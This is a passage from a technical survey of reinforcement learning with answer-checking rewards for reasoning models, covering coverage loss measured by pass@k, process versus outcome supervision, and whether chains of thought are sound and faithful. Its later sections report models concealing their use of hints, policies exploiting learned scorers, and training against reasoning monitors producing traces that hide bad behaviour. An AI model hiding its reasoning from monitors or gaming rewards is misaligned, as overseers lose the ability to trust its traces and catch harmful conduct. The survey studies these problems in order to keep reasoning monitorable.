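Suppose the model can represent the last two policies but not the filtered model. The concentrated policy has a success rate 0.05 higher, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.78 higher. It therefore scores better when 0.05 is more than 0.78β, or when β is below about 0.064. Lowering β below this threshold selects the policy that is much further from the filtered model, even though lowering β was supposed to bring the policy closer to it.

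Dymetman also trained a tiny model that generates three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The nine outputs whose first and last symbols match are correct, but the model's choice of each symbol depends only on the previous one. With β = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

Limited capacity only partly explains the collapse. A version of the model that could represent the filtered model also collapsed when trained with a small β from the start, because the steep early gradient pushed it towards a single output. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction. A large language model is far more flexible than the model in this experiment, so we can't tell from the experiment how much variety a real model will lose.

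### Whether training adds abilities

Losing variety among correct solutions to a question doesn't lower pass@k for that question. If a model always writes the same correct solution, its pass@k there is 1 for every k. A fall in pass@k means the model's success rate has dropped on some questions, which can happen if an approach that works on most questions replaces one that a few questions require.

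In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether training with verifiable rewards teaches a model to solve new problems. On six mathematics tests, they compared models before and after this training, including Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, and sampled up to 1,024 traces per question. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on questions with images.

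The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and followed both measures, in percent, on 821 held-out problems and on MATH-500:

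| Training steps | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but gradually narrows the set of problems it can solve. Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss in pass@256 came later. The early loss also depended on the algorithm. Three of the six they compared had a held-out pass@256 between 69.2% and 69.7%, about the same as the starting model's.

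Adding a KL term with a coefficient of 0.001 did not help in these tests, as pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower. Raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the starting model's recovered only part of the loss. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the traces of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every k.

### Lucky guesses

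A model that makes a thousand attempts may reach the right answer by accident. On an AIME problem, 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) gives a more extreme case, in which a starting model reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts on a test set with only 30 different answers. For this reason, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports pass@k only up to k = 32.

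Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the successful traces for the hardest questions, which a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed questions that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The programming results are also evidence against guessing, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore doesn't account for the whole pattern, but the trace checks cover few questions. The next section describes attempts to build such checks into pass@k.

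### Longer training and a statistical re-test

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and reports that it could solve kinds of puzzle on which the starting model did poorly. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which also studies prolonged training of a model of that size, reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But gains in average performance don't by themselves show that a model can solve new problems.

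In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested ProRL's mathematics and several of the models that Yue and colleagues used. Pass@k estimates at different values of k come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang calculated a margin of error for the whole curve and counted a crossover only if the trained model was clearly ahead at one k and clearly behind at a larger one.

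By this standard, many apparent crossovers are uncertain. Four models from Yue and colleagues' study fell behind their starting models on Yang's set of 1,000 problems, at values of k between 25 and 74. Only one met the criterion, and only narrowly, and it no longer did after Yang corrected for the number of models tested. This weakens the original evidence but doesn't refute it, because all four results were in the same direction and 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a small loss.

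A tight limit on trace length can also make the starting model look worse, because it often writes longer traces than the trained model and more of them get cut off. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, Yang found no crossover with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. The shortest limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's traces, compared with 12.2% of the trained model's.

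Yang then used the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, with 128 attempts at each:

| Trained model | pass@1 before (%) | pass@1 after (%) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Clear crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60 | 68 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60 | 72 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | 74 | 80 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74 | 78 | −0.1 | No |

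Prolonged training therefore did not prevent a loss of coverage in competition mathematics, although these results don't include the puzzles on which ProRL's developers based their claim. The two larger models did not lose coverage, so a loss isn't inevitable.

The small net changes combine larger gains and losses. DeepScaleR failed all 128 attempts at 33 problems that its starting model had solved at least once, but solved 12 that the starting model had not. ProRL lost 33 problems and gained 11. Some of these changes are luck, because a problem with a success rate of 1/128 goes unsolved in 128 attempts 37% of the time. But luck can't explain the changes on two AIME problems that the starting model solved 14 times each. ProRL solved one 105 times and the other not at all.

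This also shows how far real training is from the ideal KL-regularised optimum. That optimum multiplies the odds of success on every question by the same factor, exp(1/β), so two questions that start with the same success rate would also end with the same success rate.

On the problems they no longer solved, the trained models usually gave the same wrong answer, which accounted for 51% to 58% of the traces. In half the cases, it was also the starting model's most common wrong answer. For nine problems that ProRL kept failing, Yang gave it the beginning of a correct solution written by the starting model. Even with the first 4,096 tokens, ProRL reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

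Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and, separately, by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to 1,405 problems. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO models fell behind the starting model at around k = 200. At k = 4,096, they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems, which is within the margin of error. The supervised model led it by 24 problems, which is outside the margin of error. At k = 1, a typical GRPO model had gained 23 points and the supervised model 12.

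On a smaller test set, GRPO reduced the average number of different answers per question from 18 to about 4. This may revive part of the guessing objection, since a starting model that gives more different answers has more chances to get the right one by accident.

### Tasks the starting model cannot solve

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model, using greedy decoding, answered incorrectly before training and correctly after it. The starting model solved each of them at least once in 64 samples. Its average success rate on them was 23.5%, so these problems were unlikely to reveal a new ability.

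A harder test needs problems that the starting model almost never solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, designed puzzles based on an old computer game in which a player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen it in pre-training. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each.

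Ordinary GRPO with a 0/1 reward made no progress, because every reward was zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and the model began to produce an occasional full solution. When they switched back to the 0/1 reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Reinforcement learning can therefore take a model well beyond its initial abilities. But the partial credit was essential here, and a mathematics question with one short answer has no equivalent.

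Easier questions can sometimes take the place of partial credit. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studied graph-search problems, including some on which the starting model never earned a reward. When the researchers added easier versions to the training data, the model trained with Dr. GRPO learned to solve all of the problems from outcome rewards alone. They suggest that it learned skills such as backtracking on the easy problems and could then use them on the hard ones.

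*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) supports this explanation. When a model already had the component skills, reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, and the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model at large k, in tests up to k = 512. When the model lacked those skills, the starting model caught up with the trained one by k = 32.

These results are consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings if the outcome depends on the training questions. A question that the model never solves provides no training signal, so the model can learn to solve it only from other questions. The clearest examples of new ability come from artificial tasks with carefully graded difficulty. It is less certain how often ordinary collections of mathematics problems let a model progress from easier to harder problems in this way.

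### Aiming at the filtered model

If the filtered model is the right goal, one could train towards it directly. The usual KL divergence, KL(π‖filtered model), does not allow this because it is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong trace any probability, as every ordinary language model does. The forward KL, KL(filtered model‖π), is finite as long as the policy gives every correct trace some probability, and it grows without limit as the probability of any correct trace approaches zero.

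In the running example, training with the exact gradient until the success rate reaches 0.90 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.76, 0.07 and 0.07, with a forward KL of 0.44. A policy with the same success rate that kept the original proportions among A, B and C (0.45, 0.225 and 0.225) would have a forward KL of 0.11.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of divergences with an adjustable parameter α. It gives the forward KL as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL, KL(π‖filtered model), as α approaches 1. Apart from a constant and an upper limit, the reward for a trace is

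[filtered probability / π(y|x)]^(1−α).

A program can compute this because it needs only the probabilities of one given trace under the starting model and the policy, plus an estimate of p₀ from the samples. For the policy with A at 0.76, the rewards are:

| α | A | B or C | D or E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 3.67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 2.65 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

This is almost the ordinary 0/1 reward when α is close to 1. Lowering α increases the reward for correct traces that have become too rare, which restores B but also restores the flawed trace C just as strongly.

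Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on formal proofs in Lean, where a lucky guess is not a concern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200, with these results in percent:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO without a KL term | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO with a strong KL term (β = 0.1) | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
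| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Raising α generally increased accuracy on a single attempt and reduced coverage. With 256 attempts per problem, the GRPO model without a KL term solved 11 fewer problems than the starting model, and the model with α = 0.25 solved 4 more. A difference of 4 problems out of 200 could easily be chance, so there is better evidence that a low α preserves coverage than that it extends coverage.

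The strong KL term did almost as well as α = 0.25 on both measures. Yue and colleagues, whose result seems to contradict this, used a KL coefficient a hundred times smaller. The new method's main advantage may be that it offers a range of trade-offs between accuracy and coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the change in pass@256 together with pass@1, since the trade-off can't be seen from either number alone.

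Kruszewski and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of task, and training with α of 0.5 or less was unstable unless they capped the rewards. Dymetman, who worked with them on the method, reports that a separate 2025 paper, *The Choice of Divergence*, found that replacing the reverse KL improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Other remedies, such as MaxRL and the diversity scores for correct solutions in the previous section, keep the same divergence and change the reward or the weighting of questions. MaxRL usually raised pass@k above the starting model's.

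## Whether correct answers come from sound reasoning

A trace is sound if its steps are correct and lead to its answer. Trace C reaches the right answer to "What is 15% of 80?" only because two mistakes cancel, yet it earns the same reward as trace A. C accounts for 0.05 of the 0.20 probability of a correct answer, so a quarter of this model's correct answers to the question come from unsound reasoning.

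Even a sound trace may not show where an answer came from. If the model had memorised the answer 12 and then written trace A, every step would be right, but none would have produced the answer. A trace is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, which matters to anyone who reads traces to find out what a model is doing. A student who learns from the working needs it to be sound.

### Outcome and process supervision on school mathematics

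In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared supervising final answers with supervising reasoning steps, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. They measured final-answer error on 1,319 test problems. To measure trace error, annotators looked for wrong steps in 200 correctly answered problems per model. In the running example, the trace error would be 25%.

The outcome-supervised model started with five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 traces for each training question, and the researchers fine-tuned it over several rounds on the traces that reached the right answer. The process-supervised model learned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions.

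At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions. The researchers either took the most common answer or used a scorer, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. They trained one scorer on whether final answers were correct and another on annotators' labels for each step. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Training of the model | Choice among samples | Final-answer error | Trace error |
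|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Human solutions, then reference answers | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Reference answers | Answer-trained scorer | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained scorer | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step-trained scorer | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Samples that the answer-trained scorer rated highest | Answer-trained scorer | 13.8 | 5.5 |

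With majority voting, the two kinds of supervision gave almost the same final-answer error, but the outcome-supervised model had far more trace errors. In one of its solutions, the model correctly works out that someone uses six face masks a day. It then doubles this for two days on the grounds that "there are 2 days in a day".

The trace error rates are rough estimates because annotators often disagreed. For the outcome-supervised model with majority voting, both annotators found an error in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%.

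The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of grading steps. The process-supervised model was trained to imitate whole human solutions, which show both how to set out working clearly and which steps are correct. Step labels were used only to train a scorer. On the same model, that scorer did about as well as one trained on final answers, with trace errors of 3.5% and 4.4% respectively. The step labels also covered only 1,560 solutions.

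The most surprising result is in the last row, where the model had a trace error of only 5.5% despite using no human solutions or step labels apart from the five examples in its prompt. The answer-trained scorer had apparently learned to recognise sound steps. Its predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer marks used to train it only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that judging the steps was easier for the scorer than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning may be less likely to lead to a wrong answer.

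Sound reasoning may also make it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the researchers let the models decline the 30% of questions on which the scorer was least confident, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions and about threefold for the model trained on reference answers.

### Scorers trained on many more step labels

Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for process supervision in 2023, using a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. They compared only scorers, using each one to pick the best of many solutions to a problem and checking whether the chosen solution had the right final answer. The step-trained scorer multiplies its estimates of the probability that each step is correct, so one doubtful step lowers the score of the whole solution.

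With this scorer, the system solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained scorer and 61.3% for majority voting.

These two scorers had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a controlled test with smaller models. They used their best step-trained scorer in place of human annotators and labelled the same set of solutions in three ways, by marking each step, by marking whether all the steps in a solution seemed correct, and by marking only the final answer. Step labels produced the best scorer at every dataset size, and final-answer labels produced the worst. Final-answer labels would train a scorer to rate trace C highly. Labelling a solution by whether all its steps seem correct avoids that but doesn't show where a failed solution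 went wrong.

Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains the difference from the 2022 result. In their tests, a little process supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only as the number of step labels grew. They measured success at choosing solutions with correct answers. They did not report how often those solutions contained bad reasoning, or what would happen if a policy were trained on the scores.

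### Step labels inferred from answers

Later work tried to get step labels without paying annotators. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), a method called Math-Shepherd judges a step by sampling ways to continue from it and checking how often they reach the right answer. OmegaPRM uses a tree search to do this on a larger scale.

Such labels, like the credit that policy gradients give to a step, depend on what the current model tends to do next, not on whether the step is true. For example, a labelling program might approve any step from which at least one of eight continuations succeeds. With the success rates of 9% and 14% given earlier, it would approve the false statement "15% is 1.5" 53% of the time and the true statement "10% of 80 is 8" 71% of the time.

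Policies can also exploit a learned scorer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that using a model to score reasoning steps brings back this weakness, which answer checks were meant to remove.

### When outcomes are enough in theory

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether outcome supervision inherently needs much more data. They consider a fixed collection of n trajectories, each with H steps. Every step has a reward, but the data include only the total for each trajectory.

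Their method looks for a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then uses the estimated rewards as if someone had labelled the steps. The error in estimating a new policy's value is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C log|ℛ| / n),

where ℛ is the set of reward functions under consideration. C measures how well the data cover the new policy. If the new policy reaches some combination of state and action up to ten times as often as the policy that produced the data, C is 10. The number of trajectories required therefore grows as a power of H, not exponentially.

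This is surprising because errors in the estimated step rewards can cancel. One step might be rated too high and the next too low by the same amount, leaving the total correct. The proof relies on different trajectories passing through the same states. If several beginnings and endings meet at one state, they combine in different ways, and errors that cancel in one combination make the total wrong in another.

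The result needs three conditions:

- The recorded outcome is, on average, the sum of the step rewards.
- ℛ contains the true reward function.
- The data cover the new policy well enough to keep C moderate.

The last condition is hard to meet for a language model that writes one token at a time. Its state is the whole text so far, so two traces that differ in one early token never share a later state. If the new policy makes each of 100 choices in a trace twice as likely as the old one did, the complete trace becomes 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely, and C is at least that large. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they apply their result to training on preferences. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish that answers are enough to train language models efficiently.

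It also concerns only how to get a high total reward. If the total were the mark for the final answer, a policy that always writes trace C would get one.

Learning from outcomes is harder when every step has to be right. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that if the outcome equals 1 only when all H steps succeed, learning can take on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with good coverage of individual steps. For example, suppose each of 20 steps offers one right and one wrong choice, and the data contain random choices. Step labels would reveal the right choices after a handful of trajectories, but only about one trajectory in a million would succeed. When rewards add up across steps, Ren and Xie find a much smaller increase, one extra factor of H.

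Choosing which data to collect does not always help. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an efficient method for many problems in which the learner can explore. They also construct a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward when the learner sees only the outcome, but much more slowly when it sees a reward for each step.

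### Whether answer rewards favour sound traces

These worst cases don't show what usually happens in mathematics. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards correct reasoning. They assume that a sound trace is more likely to reach the right answer (probability α) than an unsound one (probability β). They count a trace as sound only if it is accurate and complete.

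If a fraction s of the traces are sound, the average GRPO advantage in a large group is

- (1 − s)(α − β)/σ for sound traces
- −s(α − β)/σ for unsound traces,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound traces therefore have a positive average advantage and unsound ones a negative average advantage.

In the running example, A and B are sound, so s = 0.15 and α = 1. Among the unsound traces, which include the incomplete trace E, only C reaches 12, so β = 0.05/0.85, or about 0.06. The average advantage is +2.0 for sound traces and −0.35 for unsound ones. The unsound average is negative because of D and E, while C has an advantage of +2.0, the same as A.

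The probability of a sound trace can fall during training even when the assumption holds, contrary to Wen and colleagues' conclusion that it rises throughout. Suppose we swap the probabilities of A and C, so that C starts at 0.10 and A at 0.05. The assumption still holds, with α = 1 and β = 0.11. With one logit per trace, following the exact gradient until the success rate reaches 0.90 brings C to 0.76 and leaves A and B at 0.07 each. The unsound share of correct answers rises from 50% to 84%. The probability of a sound trace rises at first but is falling by this point, because C is growing fast enough to take probability from A and B. A positive average advantage therefore does not guarantee growth when traces compete for probability.

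Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning. Their stronger evidence comes from a measure they call CoT-Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K reasoning traces, or chains of thought (CoT), has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. In the running example, pass@4 is 0.59 but CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 0.48.

They used CoT-Pass@K to revisit the finding of Yue and colleagues that starting models catch up with trained ones when given enough attempts. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged each reasoning trace several times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-32B again caught up with a version trained by the *DAPO* recipe when measured by ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and another competition set, and there was no improvement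 on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

The result depends heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and report results under strict and lenient rules for combining repeated judgments. But the judge is itself a reasoning model and may be more likely to accept traces written in a style like its own. It could also mark down a starting model for skipping steps, even if that model made no mistakes.

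The researchers also repeated the training and tracked how often correct answers came from sound reasoning. That share rose from the earliest steps and kept rising on both easy and hard training questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still came from flawed reasoning. In this run, answer rewards improved the reasoning much more slowly than the answers.

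### Shortcuts on two sequence problems

A program can check the reasoning more directly if the problem's short answer comes from a unique full solution. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) uses two such problems. In activity scheduling, the model must find the largest set of activities that don't overlap. In the other problem, it must find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, the longest run of rising values one can get by deleting entries. The final answer is the number of activities or values, but the model also lists them.

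The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and rewarded only the final number. On activity scheduling, the model's reasoning improved too. When they took the most common result from 256 samples, the share of test problems with the right number rose from 24% to 68%, and the share with exactly the right activities rose from 0.4% to 34%.

On increasing subsequences, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. Its majority answers still became more accurate, but it rarely identified the right subsequence. A small reward for keeping the required format made it write longer traces again, but it still rarely identified the right subsequence.

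Alam and Rastogi looked for shortcuts by trying to predict the model's answers from simple features of the list, such as its length and how often values rise. These features explained 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none in the starting model's. This suggests that the model learned rules of thumb, but it isn't conclusive. Some of the features come from patience sorting, an exact method for solving the problem, so the answers of a model that solved it properly would also be predictable. The lost reasoning and the wrong subsequences are better evidence of a shortcut.

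Rewarding the exact list instead of the number helped on both problems. On increasing subsequences, the share of correct majority lists rose from about 8% to 42%. The right number also became more common, so in this case the stricter reward improved both the answers and the underlying solutions.

Rewarding an intermediate step did not work as well. The standard method for activity scheduling first sorts the activities by finishing time, so the researchers tried rewarding only a correct sort. The model then gave the sorted list as its final answer, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Combining this reward with the others restored accuracy but did not improve the sorting.

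The sorted lists also raise doubts about faithfulness. Models trained on exact lists usually began by writing out the activities in what looked like sorted order, but only about 2% of these lists were sorted correctly. The models found the right schedule far more often, so most of their correct schedules could not have come from this step.

### Correct paths after irrelevant traces

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trace has to be relevant to the problem at all. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the search algorithm A* explored it, and the resulting path. A program could check every operation in a model's trace, so no person or language model had to interpret the reasoning.

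For some models, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with a correct path but a trace from another maze. On mazes without loops, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of the test problems. Training with the right traces raised this to 79.9%, and training with shuffled traces raised it to 83.3%. On grids with randomly placed walls, the figures were 56.2% with the right traces and 89.1% with shuffled traces. The models trained on shuffled traces never produced a trace that was valid for the maze they were given.

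These models learned by imitating traces and paths. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained them further with GRPO, which is more relevant to answer-level training. The next table gives results in percent for the models that had learned from the right traces. The last column is the product of the other two, which is the share of all attempts with both a correct path and a valid trace.

| Type of maze | Stage | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths | Both correct |
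|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Before GRPO | 79.9 | 97.1 | 78 |
| No loops | After GRPO | 89.6 | 98.2 | 88 |
| Random walls | Before GRPO | 56.2 | 81.1 | 46 |
| Random walls | After GRPO | 89.1 | 43.4 | 39 |

On mazes without loops, GRPO improved the paths and slightly improved the traces. On grids with random walls, it made correct paths much more common, but the share of attempts with sound reasoning fell. Wen and colleagues' argument implies that this share should have risen.

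A single illegal operation invalidates a trace that may contain thousands of tokens, so an invalid trace could still be mostly right. The models had also never learned ordinary language, although Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results when they fine-tuned the pre-trained Qwen3-8B on the same kinds of traces. The experiments show that a trace can improve answers without describing a valid solution, and that rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily make the traces valid. They don't show how often this happens when a large model explains a mathematics problem in words.

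Trace length was also an unreliable measure of difficulty. A model trained on loop-free mazes wrote longer traces on similar mazes when A* needed more work. On grids with random walls, which it had not seen in training, the correlation between trace length and A*'s work was only 0.02.

### How faithful traces are

A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to the question that suggests a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, a faithful trace should mention the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites 2025 results from Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases.

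*Lie to Me* (2026) later extended the tests to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* gives faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9% for 12 such models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

The studies behind these figures used different models and hints, so the figures don't establish that models became much more faithful between 2025 and 2026. Studies also usually rely on a classifier or another model to determine whether a trace acknowledges the hint, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that the result depends on the classifier.

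Other tests change a step in the trace and measure the effect on the answer. In one experiment in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, changes stopped affecting the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. The later steps may still be faithful, because the model may have finished its calculation by then and be checking or restating the result.

The most direct evidence on answer rewards comes from another 2026 experiment described there, in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy stayed about the same. One would expect this if training rewards whatever leads to the right answer, regardless of whether the model describes it honestly. But the size of the effect probably depends on the model and the measure, and some training methods appear to help. *Lie to Me* cites work in which training explicitly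 for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasoning.

A trace also has to be readable for anyone to judge whether its reasoning is sound. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent final response. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was notably more legible, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably make reasoning unreadable.

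### The case for leaving the reasoning unsupervised

If answer rewards leave some traces unsound or unfaithful, it seems natural to reward better traces, and both early comparisons include safety arguments for doing so. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model trained on outcomes may learn to exploit flaws in how those outcomes are measured. Uesato and colleagues argued that a system rewarded for overall user satisfaction might learn to influence users' preferences. If people instead judge each action on its merits, the system gains nothing from changing how they judge later actions.

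The opposing argument is that rewarding traces for looking acceptable can make them less useful as evidence. People or automated monitors can read a trace for signs that a model is doing something harmful, but after such training, a clean trace may show only that the model has learned to write clean traces. OpenAI reported in 2025 that training against a monitor that reads the reasoning can produce traces that hide bad behaviour from the monitor. OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that see the model's outputs and not its trace.

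Both sides want readable and honest reasoning, but they disagree about whether a grader can tell honest reasoning from reasoning that only looks good. In arithmetic a grader often can, because a claim such as "15% is 1.5" is plainly false. A grader has much less evidence when it judges a model's intentions from the text.

Pure answer-level rewards follow OpenAI's proposal because the checker reads only the final answer. In practice, developers often add rewards that act on the trace, such as the language reward for DeepSeek-R1 or the length penalty in *DAPO*. These exert much weaker pressure than a penalty for suspicious content, but they mean that the reasoning is not entirely unsupervised.

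*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that even training on outputs alone can make reasoning traces less informative, and gives two reasons. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may also make its reasoning look safe. In addition, the output depends on the text before it, so rewarding a safe-looking output can reinforce safe-looking reasoning that made the output more likely.

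The first is less of a concern when the output is just a number, which has no safe or unsafe appearance to imitate. The second applies to any outcome reward, because policy gradients give credit to every token in a rewarded trace. The paper also proposes two changes to training that reduce the problem. Hiding the reasoning from graders therefore removes one source of pressure on it, but developers still need to measure whether the traces remain informative.
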